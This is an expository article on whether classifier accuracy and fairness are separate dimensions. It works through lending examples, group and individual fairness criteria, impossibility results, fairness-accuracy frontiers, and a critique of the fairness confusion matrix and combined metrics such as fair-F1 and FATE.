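# Accuracy and fairness as separate dimensions in evaluating classifiers

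## What accuracy and fairness mean for a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and those unlikely to. Accuracy is how often its predictions are right, and fairness is whether people get proper treatment whatever their sex, race or age. A prediction can be right even though it depends on the applicant's sex, and one that ignores sex can be wrong, so some researchers score accuracy and fairness separately. Others hold that accuracy is part of fairness, or that increasing one usually reduces the other. Critics of this last view attribute the apparent trade-off to biased data or poorly tuned models. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "fairness" has many meanings here, while "accuracy" has one standard meaning.

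### A lender's predictions

A lender, for example, might have records of past borrowers. Each record lists features, such as income and credit history, and a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A learning algorithm finds patterns that link features to labels, and the resulting classifier predicts a label for each new applicant. It usually does this by estimating the applicant's probability of repayment, called a score, and predicting 1 if the score is above some threshold. In this example, the lender approves every applicant with a prediction of 1 and rejects the rest.

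To check the classifier, the lender compares predictions with labels and counts the results in a table known as a confusion matrix. The invented figures below cover 1,000 women and 1,000 men. (A real lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This one does.)

| | Women approved | Women refused | Men approved | Men refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 300 | 100 |
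| Would default | 50 (false positives) | 150 (true negatives) | 150 | 450 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded label. Here it is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%, for each sex. The recorded label may differ from what the lender cares about. Lenders also weight the two kinds of mistake differently, but accuracy counts them equally. In a credit example from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), lending is profitable only if at least 82% of borrowers repay, so a bad loan costs about four and a half times as much as a missed good one. For this reason, some researchers use the decision-maker's profit or "utility" instead of accuracy.

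The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive, here 80% of the women and 40% of the men. Sex is the sensitive attribute, a feature on which treatment should not depend. Deleting it from the records has a limited effect because other features carry much of the same information. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) lists occupation, income and working hours as possible stand-ins for gender, and postcode for race.

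### Five definitions of fairness

Write Y for the label and Ŷ for the prediction. The simplest criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men)

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same percentage of each group, whatever the repayment records look like. The lender above fails it, with 65% of women approved and 45% of men. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) gives distrust of the labels as one reason to want it. If repayment records are less reliable for one group than for another, any criterion that uses them is also less reliable for that group. Hardt, Price and Srebro object that a lender could approve well-qualified women and unqualified men and still pass, if it approved the same percentage of each. A lender who predicted every repayment perfectly would also fail if the groups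 repaid at different rates, because its approval rates would match their repayment rates.

Their own proposal, equal opportunity, looks only at the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, men)

The quantity on each side is the true positive rate, and it is 75% for both sexes in the table (600 of 800 and 300 of 400). The criterion protects creditworthy applicants from a higher risk of refusal on account of their group. Equalized odds is stricter and makes the same demand for the people who would default:

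P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, men), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender passes because its rate is 25% for both sexes. The criterion protects each group from more than its share of false positives or false negatives, and a classifier that works well only for the majority will fail it.

Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the people whom the lender approved and compares how many of them repay:

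P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, women) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, men)

Predictive parity requires an approval to mean the same chance of repayment whoever receives it. In the table, 92% of the approved women repay, compared with 67% of the approved men, so the lender does not meet this criterion. Mitchell and colleagues associate predictive parity with the decision-maker's point of view, because a lender knows its own predictions before it knows the outcomes. They associate equalized odds with the applicants' point of view.

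All four are properties of a whole set of predictions. One applicant's result cannot have demographic parity, and a lender can satisfy a group criterion while treating particular women differently from men with identical finances. Individual fairness addresses this. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, state it as a limit on how far two people's treatment may differ:

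D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here M(x) is the pair of probabilities, of approval and of refusal, that the classifier gives to applicant x. D measures the distance between two such pairs, and d measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose at hand. Similar individuals receive similar predictions, which protects each person from being treated worse than someone who is similar in the relevant ways. Defining d is difficult because somebody has to decide how alike two loan applicants are. Dwork and colleagues, who imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing the measure, call its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. A narrower version avoids most of this difficulty by comparing each applicant only with counterparts, which are copies of the applicant with only the sensitive attribute changed. In *Accurate Fairness*, Li, Wu and Su (2022)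 use this version and sort predictions by whether they are fair in this sense and whether they are correct, which gives four kinds of prediction.

None of these criteria guarantees a useful classifier. A lender who approves everyone satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and individual fairness, but in the example is right 60% of the time. Only predictive parity fails, because the share of approved applicants who repay equals each group's base rate, and the base rates differ.

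### Why the group criteria conflict

The lender in the table meets equalized odds and misses both demographic parity and predictive parity. Better engineering would not have got it all three. A group's approval rate is a weighted average, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by

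(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

which here is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly the gap between 65% and 45%. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal, or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case the lender approves future defaulters as readily as future repayers, and its predictions carry no information.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar identity for predictive parity. With PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay,

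FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a classifier has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate has to differ between them. If the lender wanted approved men to repay as often as approved women while keeping the men's true positive rate at 75%, it would have to cut the men's false positive rate from 25% to about 4%, with the women's still at 25%. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that the only exception is a classifier that makes no false positives. A lender that never approved a defaulter could equalize all three measures and still turn away many good borrowers.

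Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They wanted scores to be accurate as probabilities in each group, so that 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. They also wanted repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters likewise. These conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can approximately hold only if one of those is approximately true. Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers on educational and employment tests had already encountered the problem in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper adds that passing any finite checklist of group criteria never certifies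 a model as fair, because the model violates some further criterion if the groups' data differ at all.

These theorems show that fairness criteria conflict with one another, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues present their own result. They do not prove that fairness reduces accuracy. Accuracy enters only as a condition, and its effect depends on the criteria involved. Perfect prediction removes the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. However, better prediction also tends to increase the difference between TPR and FPR, which widens the gap in approval rates and makes demographic parity harder to reach. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) conclude both that one cannot have every kind of fairness and that one cannot maximise fairness and accuracy together. The impossibility theorem they cite supports the first conclusion.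 For the second, they argue separately that ignoring a sensitive attribute discards information whenever the attribute helps to predict the outcome.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Whether a lender must give up accuracy to make its classifier fairer depends on which other classifiers it could have built. Each of these can be plotted by its accuracy and its gap on a chosen fairness criterion, such as the difference in approval rates. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) says that one classifier dominates another if it has both a lower error and a smaller gap. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of classifiers that no other dominates. A lender can improve both accuracy and fairness until its classifier reaches the frontier, after which it can narrow the gap only by giving up accuracy. If the most accurate classifier also has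 the smallest gap, the frontier is a single point and there is no tradeoff.

Each criterion has its own frontier, and the loss from imposing it can vary a great deal. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute, Hardt and colleagues calculated the largest profit a lender could make under several rules. A single threshold for all races, which satisfies none of the group criteria above, kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are for profit, with bad loans weighted heavily, so they do not translate directly into accuracy.

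The frontier also depends on which classifiers are considered available. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, allow every possible decision rule, including rules that use the sensitive attribute, and measure performance by the decision-maker's utility. They prove that for a wide range of group criteria, the best rules set a separate threshold on the probability of repayment for each group. Under certain fairness measures, some of these rules favour the applicants less likely to repay. They also prove that the position of this outer frontier depends on the population and the chosen measures of utility and fairness, not on the training technique. A frontier that an engineer draws from one family of models may lie well inside this limit.

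Better or worse inputs move the frontier too. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, define fairness as a small difference between two groups' error rates and accuracy as low error rates for both. If the records describe one group much more precisely than the other, even the classifier best suited to the worse-recorded group may make more errors on that group than on the other. In that case, the frontier can include a section where both groups' error rates rise as the difference between them falls. A lender who moved along this section would be levelling down, reaching equality by making results worse for one group without making them better for another. The lender would still be on the frontier by this definition, but Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should want to be there.

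### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

People who want to score accuracy and fairness separately sometimes call the two orthogonal, a geometric term for lines at right angles. For a classifier, the term can mean three different things.

Logical independence means that every combination can occur: correct and fair, correct and unfair, wrong and fair, and wrong and unfair. One example of each combination is enough to prove independence.

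Fairness and correctness are statistically independent if fair predictions are correct as often as unfair ones. Suppose that a lender makes 1,000 predictions, 800 of them correct, and that 720 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones are fair, meaning that they are the same for all counterparts. All four combinations occur, so fairness and correctness are logically independent. They are not statistically independent, because 90% of the fair predictions are correct, against 40% of the unfair ones, and learning that a prediction was fair would be a good reason to trust it more. Statistical independence would require 640 of the 800 fair predictions to be correct.

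Practical independence means that the lender can improve one property without worsening the other. Testing for it requires comparing classifiers, so a table of one classifier's predictions is not enough. A lender might find the counts of 640 and 160 expected under statistical independence and still be on the frontier, where any change that treats more applicants like their counterparts also discards useful information. Another lender might find the more uneven counts of 720 and 80, then collect better records for the group it had served badly and improve both accuracy and fairness.

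Calling accuracy and fairness separate can mean that all four combinations of correct or wrong and fair or unfair predictions occur, that the two properties are statistically independent, or that a classifier can be made fairer without losing accuracy. The second claim implies the first if the classifier makes some fair and some unfair predictions, and some correct and some wrong ones. Apart from this, evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. An example of a correct but unfair loan decision doesn't establish how common such decisions are, or how much accuracy, if any, the lender would lose by correcting them.

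## The case for scoring accuracy and fairness separately

The argument for separate scores requires only that accuracy and fairness be logically independent. If a prediction can be correct but unfair, or wrong but fair, a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, so an evaluator has to measure both. Li and colleagues start with two ways a bank can go wrong. It may predict accurately from its past records but reproduce, or even exaggerate, an old preference for privileged applicants. It can also treat all applicants alike by giving them the same access to loans, but then it lends to people who won't repay.

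Two classifiers can be almost equally accurate but differ widely in fairness. In an experiment with data from Ctrip, a large online travel agency, researchers trained two neural networks to recommend a type of room service to each customer. They then checked whether the recommendation would change if the customer had different booking habits but paid the same price for the same room. The networks were right 66.4% and 66.6% of the time, but one network's recommendation stayed the same for 52% of customers and the other's for only 35%.

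Researchers who test language models make a similar case. Huang, Yan and colleagues, in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, complain that fairness benchmarks mix up factual correctness with fairness as a social norm, although an answer can have either without the other. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, call fairness and performance "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that the two have independent scopes and purposes, not that a developer can improve one without harming the other. On their test sentences, none of the models they plotted was clearly better than the rest on both.

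### Four kinds of prediction

Li and colleagues sort predictions with a two-by-two table, the fairness confusion matrix. To place an applicant in it, an evaluator runs the classifier on the applicant's record and on every counterpart, then compares all the results with the applicant's recorded label.

| | Same prediction for every counterpart | Different prediction for at least one counterpart |
|---|---|---|
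| Matches the label | True fair | True biased |
| Does not match the label | False fair | False biased |

Suppose a woman would repay a loan. If the lender approves her and would also approve a man with the same finances, the prediction is true fair. If it approves her but would refuse the man, the prediction is true biased. If it refuses her and would also refuse the man, the prediction is false fair, because the lender makes the same mistake regardless of the applicant's sex. If it refuses her but would approve the man, the prediction is false biased. Because there are only two possible predictions, anyone who receives a false biased prediction has a counterpart who would have received the correct one.

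The test is strict when there are many counterparts, because a prediction counts as biased if it differs for even one of them. One of the datasets Li and colleagues use is Adult, a set of American census records for predicting income. They treat gender, age and race as sensitive, with 2, 71 and 5 possible values, so each person has 710 versions including the original. The share of fair predictions therefore depends partly on how many attributes the evaluator calls sensitive and how many values each one has in the data.

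The similarly named "fairness-confusion tensor" in *FACT* (2020) is a stack of ordinary confusion matrices, one per group, like the lender's table of women and men in the previous section. An evaluator can read each group's true positive rate and approval rate from it, but it contains no counterparts. The fairness confusion matrix includes counterparts but pools all the groups, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether women or men get most of the mistakes.

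### Requiring both at once

Having separated the two properties, Li and colleagues define a standard that combines them. Write x for an applicant's ordinary features, a for the sensitive ones and y for the recorded label. A classifier f is accurately fair to the applicant if, for every possible value a′ of the sensitive features,

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K × d((x, a), (x, a′))

D is the distance between the label and a prediction, d is the distance between the applicant and the counterpart, and K is a constant of zero or more that sets how much leeway the classifier has. When a′ = a, d is zero, so the prediction for the real applicant must be exactly right. A counterpart's prediction may differ from the label by at most Kd. If predictions are either 0 or 1 and this bound is below 1, the counterpart's prediction must also match the label, which makes the applicant's prediction "true fair". Li and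 colleagues call this strict version accurate parity.

Accurate fairness is more demanding than the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, at least among counterparts. The distance between the applicant's prediction and a counterpart's can't exceed the sum of the two predictions' distances from the label. The applicant's distance from the label is zero and the counterpart's is within the bound, so the distance between their predictions is within the bound too. Individual fairness doesn't imply accurate fairness, because the lender who approves everyone satisfies individual fairness but not accurate fairness.

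Li and colleagues also prove that accurate parity implies demographic parity and equal error rates between groups. Their result holds on an augmented population that contains every real applicant and every counterpart. Each counterpart has the same label as the original, so the women in this population are copies of the men with the same repayment records, and both groups have the same base rate by construction. The result therefore does not escape the impossibility theorems. If base rates differ between groups of real applicants, even a classifier that is true fair for every one of those applicants would fail demographic parity.

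### More information than two totals

An evaluator could simply report two percentages, one for correct predictions and one for fair ones. The table contains additional information about how far they overlap. Take two lenders who each assess ten applicants:

| | True fair | True biased | False fair | False biased | Correct | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender one | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
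| Lender two | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Both lenders' classifiers are 70% accurate and 70% fair. Li and colleagues distinguish such classifiers with two ratios. Fair-precision is the share of correct predictions that are fair, or TF/(TF + TB) in the matrix's notation. Lender one's fair-precision is 5/7, or 71%, and lender two's is 4/7, or 57%. Fair-recall is the share of fair predictions that are correct, or TF/(TF + FF), and has the same values in this example.

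With these totals, the number of true fair predictions could be anything from four to seven. Knowing it lets us fill in the other three cells by subtraction, so the matrix adds only one number to the two percentages, but that number reflects how applicants are treated. Lender one gives five applicants a right answer that doesn't depend on their sex, but it also wrongly assesses one applicant whose counterpart it gets right. Lender two makes no errors of that kind, but it has one fewer true fair result. Lender one does better on the ratios, though someone who considered false biased decisions much worse than the other failures could reasonably prefer lender two.

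All four cells contain predictions in practice too. Li and colleagues trained neural networks on three standard datasets. Before any correction for bias, an average of 82.7% of the predictions were true fair, 4.4% true biased, 10.5% false fair and 2.4% false biased. These results show that accuracy and fairness are logically independent under the counterpart definition of fairness, but not that they are statistically independent.

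### Training a classifier to be true fair

Li and colleagues object that existing methods for reducing bias treat accuracy as a separate matter, and so may buy individual fairness with mistakes. Their alternative is a training method that puts both into one objective. It is called Siamese because it runs identical copies of a model side by side. It works as follows:

1. For each training record, the program generates the counterparts by substituting other values of the sensitive attributes. Each counterpart keeps the original's label.
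2. It feeds the original and its counterparts to copies of the model. The copies share one set of parameters, so they are really one model with several inputs at once.
3. It adds up the prediction errors of all the copies, measured against the original's label, plus a penalty for each copy. The penalty is a multiplier times the amount by which the prediction exceeds the accurate fairness bound.
4. It adjusts the parameters to lower this total. It also raises the multiplier wherever a prediction is outside the bound, which makes the same violation more costly in the next round, and lowers it towards zero where there is slack.
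5. It repeats the process until the parameters settle or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

This trains the model to disregard the sensitive attributes, even without the penalty. After step 1, the training data for 40-year-old women include everyone in the records, each rewritten as a 40-year-old woman but keeping their own label. The data for 60-year-old men include the same people with the same labels. The same predictions fit both sets best, so using age or sex does not improve the model's fit to the training data.

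The table below gives the results for neural networks, in per cent. The first two columns average the results on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, a recidivism dataset. To save computation on Ctrip, the method used only the highest and lowest values of each sensitive attribute.

| | Three datasets: before | After | Ctrip, three layers: before | After | Ctrip, five layers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
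| Accuracy | 87.1 | 87.4 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| Fair | 93.3 | 98.6 | 52.4 | 90.2 | 35.2 | 95.8 |
| True fair | 82.7 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 62.0 | 28.1 | 63.7 |
| True biased | 4.4 | 0.8 | 25.1 | 4.0 | 38.5 | 1.8 |
| False fair | 10.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 7.1 | 32.1 |
| False biased | 2.4 | 0.7 | 22.5 | 5.8 | 26.3 | 2.4 |

Accuracy hardly changed on these datasets, while the share of predictions that were fair in this sense rose on all of them, from about 44% to 93% on average for Ctrip. The paper's headline accuracy gains for Siamese training, 8% to 14%, are larger because they are measured against other methods of reducing bias, most of which had lost a good deal of accuracy. Against the uncorrected network, the gain is 0.3 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Another method, SenSeI, made slightly more predictions fair (99.4%) and had a much smaller gap in approval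 rates between groups, but its accuracy was only 85.1%. A developer who wanted group parity might well choose SenSeI.

False fair predictions became more common on all the datasets. On Ctrip, they rose from 11% to 28% for one network and from 7% to 32% for the other. The rise is mostly arithmetic, because the false fair and false biased shares add up to the error rate, which barely changed. As the false biased share of the three-layer network fell by 16.7 points, its false fair share rose by 17. Siamese training moved predictions from the biased column of the matrix to the fair one but left nearly as many of them wrong. When a Ctrip customer gets a wrong recommendation, a customer with other habits is now more likely to get the same one. That is progress against discrimination, but it doesn't improve the service. Li and colleagues say that any further improvement for these customers has to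 come from better accuracy.

Group fairness didn't clearly improve either. On the original records of the three datasets, the average gap in positive prediction rates rose from 10.5 to 11.1 points, and Li and colleagues' measure of unequal odds rose from 4.6 to 5.1. On the augmented population, the gap in positive predictions fell from 4.5 points to 0.3. They emphasise the augmented figures as a sign that individual and group fairness go together. But demographic parity was meant to measure the gap between real men and real women, and the augmented population equalises their other features before comparing them.

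### Defects that one-sided tests overlook

Accuracy and fairness also need separate scores in testing. Some engineers test a neural network's robustness by changing its inputs slightly and looking for wrong predictions. Others test its individual fairness by looking for inputs whose counterparts get a different prediction. In *RobustFair*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that each kind of test misses one category in the matrix. Robustness tests miss true biased predictions because they are correct, and fairness tests miss false fair predictions because they are the same for all counterparts.

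Their own program searches for all three kinds of defect. It starts from a real record and selects the counterpart whose loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from the label, is most sensitive to small changes in the features. It then examines each ordinary feature, such as income. If changing the feature in some direction would raise the loss for both the record and its counterpart, the program makes that change, which pushes both towards the same mistake and so towards a false fair case. If the change would raise one loss and lower the other, the program can use it to make the two predictions differ. Moving the original record towards the right answer and the counterpart away from it leads to a true biased case, and the reverse leads to a false biased one. The program then makes smaller changes around the cases it has already found.

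Averaged over four datasets, the program generated about 9,110 artificial cases, of which 3,979 were true biased, 1,778 false fair and 1,968 false biased. Testing only for correctness would have missed the true biased cases, which make up just over half of the defects, and testing only for fairness would have missed the false fair ones, just under a quarter. APGD, an existing robustness test that wasn't designed with the matrix in mind, perhaps provides better evidence. When Li and colleagues added counterparts to the cases it had produced, 23% were true biased, all of which would have been counted as successes for the network.

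In the paper's headline figures, RobustFair found 3.4 to 8.2 times as many wrong predictions as the robustness tests and 2.2 to 7.8 times as many biased ones as the fairness tests, but it also generated far more cases. On Adult it produced 14,209, against 2,366 for ADF, the stronger of the two fairness tests, and 67% of its cases were biased, compared with 88% of ADF's. ADF had the higher rate of biased cases on three of the four datasets. An invented applicant has no repayment history, so the program has to estimate the label, and whether a generated case counts as "wrong" depends on that estimate. These counts do not measure how often the defects occur among real applicants, because the program was searching for defects.

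The generated cases were useful for retraining, however. After the researchers added the cases most similar to the original data, the share of fair predictions rose from 79.3% to 89.0% and the share of true fair predictions rose from 73.0% to 80.2%, while accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.3%. The paper's claim that this was done "without compromising accuracy" is slightly overstated, but networks retrained with cases from other tests lost about as much accuracy, and most gained far less fairness.

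### What a counterpart cannot reveal

All of these results use one narrow idea of fairness, which a classifier can satisfy by never receiving the sensitive attribute. It then can't distinguish an applicant from a counterpart, so it gives both the same prediction. Its biased cells are empty and its fair-precision is 100%. This is true even if the classifier relies on a proxy. A lender could refuse everyone from postcodes where most residents are Black, without ever recording race, and the matrix would show no bias, because changing an applicant's race on paper doesn't change their postcode.

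Something like this happens with real data even when the classifier receives the attribute. In an appendix to *Accurate Fairness*, Li and colleagues report that uncorrected logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, gave every person the same prediction as all of his or her counterparts, to the three decimal places shown. Its positive prediction rates still differed between groups by 9.0 points, not much less than the neural network's 10.5. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result from another dataset, where switching race changed only 28 of 10,949 logistic regression predictions. A classifier can get a perfect score on the counterpart test and still have a large gap between groups, although the gap doesn't prove unfairness, since base rates may differ.

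Siamese training teaches a model to ignore the sensitive attributes, so the obvious control would have been a network trained on the same data with gender, age and race deleted. Li and colleagues compare Siamese training with the uncorrected network and four other methods, but not with this one. It would be hard to beat, because all of its predictions would be fair by their definition and its true fair share would therefore equal its accuracy. The uncorrected network was 87.1% accurate and the Siamese one 86.7% true fair, so deletion would do better on the paper's main measure if it lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points. On Ctrip, the uncorrected network was 66.4% accurate, and a network without the six booking habits would need an accuracy of only just over 62.0% to beat the three-layer Siamese network. The published figures don't show whether deletion would keep accuracy high enough.

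One reply is to build more realistic counterparts. If women in the records earn less because of their sex, a woman's male counterpart should perhaps have a higher income as well as a different entry under "sex". *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) contrasts changing one attribute alone with changing it and whatever depends on it. The choice can decide the result, as it did in a search for people who had benefited from their gender in a setting with a known bias. A method that held all else equal found cases, and two methods that adjusted the other features found none. Adjusting income also requires a causal model of how sex affects it, and people who disagree about discrimination are likely to disagree about that model too.

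A simpler reply is to keep the counterpart test to detect direct dependence on the attribute, and to report a group measure next to it. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), which tests language models that label political-style statements true or false, measures how often a verdict flips when the speaker's gender changes and separately compares error rates between genders. It also records the direction of the flips, which the fairness confusion matrix leaves out. The matrix can count a decision as biased whether the applicant gets a loan that the counterpart would have been refused or is refused a loan that the counterpart would have got. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), 8.0% of decisions on the Adult data flipped when the protected attributes changed, but only 0.9% were cases where the person would have advanced without those attributes.

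Language models sometimes change their answers when any part of the wording changes, so a flip after swapping one name for another may just be noise. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) therefore also makes 20 random word substitutions of the same length in each test case, and attributes flips to the name only if the name swap causes more of them than the random substitutions do. Without such a control, some instability is counted as bias.

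### Putting the two back into one number

Once a table has four cells, people want a single score to rank models by. Li and colleagues provide one, called fair-F1, which is the harmonic mean of fair-precision and fair-recall. It simplifies to

fair-F1 = 2TF / (2TF + TB + FF)

The formula leaves out false biased predictions, so classifiers with very different accuracy can get the same score. A classifier with 60% true fair, 10% true biased, 10% false fair and 20% false biased predictions is 70% accurate and scores 0.857. One with 75% true fair, 12.5% true biased, 12.5% false fair and no false biased predictions is 87.5% accurate and gets the same score. So does one with 6% true fair, 1% true biased, 1% false fair and 92% false biased predictions, which is only 7% accurate.

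The flaw comes from copying the ordinary F1 score, which is used for spam filters and search engines and leaves out true negatives. The omission does little harm there, because leaving out millions of irrelevant pages is no achievement for a search engine. In fair-F1, the missing cell contains people who got a wrong answer and would have got a different one with another sex or race. The published results include a mild example. The uncorrected neural network and the plain logistic regression have almost the same fair-F1, 0.913 and 0.914, but 6.8% of the network's predictions are biased and none of the regression's are. The true fair share at least shows a difference, with 82.7% for the network and 84.6% for the regression.

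Multiplying the two totals avoids the problem of the missing cell but loses information about how they overlap. Both of the ten-applicant lenders above would score 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Wang and colleagues use such a product for language models. Their test sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as a physician praising a nurse for "her" or "his" quick response, and the model has to identify whom the pronoun refers to. Each answer gets a value between −1 (certain and wrong) and 1 (certain and right). The fairness score, UCerF, is 1 minus half the difference between the values for the two pronouns, averaged over all sentences. They multiply this score by accuracy.

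On Wang and colleagues' dataset, Mistral-7B was 79.9% accurate with a fairness score of 0.678, and Pythia-12B was 73.9% accurate with a fairness score of 0.733. Multiplying accuracy by fairness gives 0.542 for Mistral-7B and 0.541 for Pythia-12B, which makes them look interchangeable. But a user who cares mainly about correct answers should prefer Mistral-7B, and one worried about gender bias should prefer Pythia-12B. The fairness score alone would also mislead. The small model Pythia-1B came first on fairness and last on accuracy, largely because it had low confidence in its answers whichever pronoun was used. Wang and colleagues present the product as a simple demonstration and also plot accuracy and fairness on separate axes, which is more informative.

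Medical researchers often use a score that measures change instead. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, introduced it as the Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency, or FATE, to evaluate a method for making skin disease classifiers fairer:

FATE = (ACC_m − ACC_b)/ACC_b − λ × (FC_m − FC_b)/FC_b

ACC is accuracy and FC is the size of a gap between groups, so a lower FC is better. The letter b marks the original model and m the corrected one. The weight λ sets how much fairness matters, and Xu and colleagues set it to 1 "for simplification". With λ at 1, a 1% cut in the gap offsets a 1% relative loss of accuracy, however small the original gap.

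In their best result, on a dataset of 16,577 skin images with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, Xu and colleagues' method reduced an already very small gap in true negative rates from about 1.0 percentage point to 0.48. Accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.7%. FATE subtracts the relative loss in accuracy, about 3%, from the relative reduction in the gap, about 52%, which gives the method a score of 0.488, more than twice that of any competitor. In absolute terms, however, accuracy fell by 2.8 points while the gap narrowed by only about half a point. When fairness is measured by equalized odds, the method also has a much higher FATE than CFair, 0.235 to 0.101, although CFair improved both fairness and accuracy. Xu and colleagues do warn that FATE should accompany the separate measures, not replace them.

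Scores from different papers aren't comparable either, because each is relative to its own starting model. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, tested the same method on the same image collection, again with λ = 1. They used a smaller network, sorted the images into 114 conditions instead of the 9 categories Xu and colleagues had used, and replaced accuracy with the ordinary F1 score. The method's FATE for the gap in true negative rates was 0.011.

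## How far the two scores are independent in practice

Under the counterpart definition, accuracy and fairness are logically independent but statistically related. In the published results, biased predictions are right less often than fair ones. When whole models are compared, however, the more accurate ones are fairer on some tests and less fair on others.

### Biased predictions are more often wrong

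Li and colleagues do not test whether the two scores are statistically independent, but readers can check this from the published rates. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, 87.1% of the uncorrected network's predictions were correct. Of all its predictions, 4.4% were correct but biased ("true biased"), so about 5% of the correct predictions were biased. Another 2.4% were wrong and biased ("false biased"), which is about 19% of the 12.9% that were wrong. The uncorrected Ctrip networks show a similar pattern, with much higher rates of bias.

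| Uncorrected network | Correct predictions that were biased | Wrong predictions that were biased | Accuracy of fair predictions | Accuracy of biased predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three datasets | 5% | 19% | 89% | 65% |
| Ctrip, three layers | 38% | 67% | 79% | 53% |
| Ctrip, five layers | 58% | 79% | 80% | 59% |

If the two properties were statistically independent, the first two percentages in each row would be equal, and so would the last two. Only 0.9% of predictions on the three datasets would be both false and biased, instead of the actual 2.4%.

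Li and colleagues report results for six methods of correcting a network for bias. Under all six, wrong predictions on the three datasets were still biased more often than correct ones. After Siamese training, for instance, 5.6% of wrong predictions were biased, compared with 0.9% of correct ones.

The first row of the table averages three datasets, which could exaggerate the link. If a network made more errors and more biased predictions on one dataset than on the others, pooling the results would produce a difference even if none existed within any single dataset. But each Ctrip row comes from a single dataset, and the difference is larger in those rows.

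### Why the two are linked

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The following derivation is not in Li and colleagues' paper and assumes a simpler case than their data. Suppose the label is 1 or 0 and the sensitive attribute has two values, so each applicant has exactly one counterpart. The evaluator gives both members of each pair the same label and scores both predictions.

If the lender treats the two differently, it approves one and refuses the other. They have the same label, so one of these predictions is right and the other is wrong. Exactly half of all biased predictions are therefore correct, however accurate the lender is overall. Write e for the error rate, b for the share of predictions that are biased, and w for the share that belong to pairs where both predictions are wrong. Then

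e = b/2 + w

and since w cannot be negative,

b ≤ 2e

The share of predictions that are biased is at most twice the error rate. If a lender's predictions are wrong 5% of the time, at most 10% of them can be biased.

Statistical independence would require biased predictions to be right as often as predictions in general. Biased predictions are right half the time, so a lender with any biased pairs can meet this condition only if its overall accuracy is exactly 50%. If its overall accuracy is higher, it is less accurate on its biased predictions than on its fair ones. For example, a lender with 90% accuracy and 10% biased predictions would be right on about 94% of its fair predictions and 50% of its biased ones.

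High accuracy on this population rules out widespread bias, but a classifier that is perfectly fair by this test can have any level of accuracy. For example, a lender who approves everyone is perfectly fair, but might be right 95% of the time in one town and 40% in another.

The limit on bias also disappears if the evaluator scores only the original records, as people normally do when measuring accuracy. Suppose every woman in the records repaid and every man defaulted. A lender that approves all women and refuses all men is 100% accurate on these records, but all its predictions are biased. Adding the counterparts would reduce its accuracy to 50%. The example is extreme, but people who want a separate fairness score worry most about situations like this, where the sensitive attribute predicts the recorded label and the classifier uses it.

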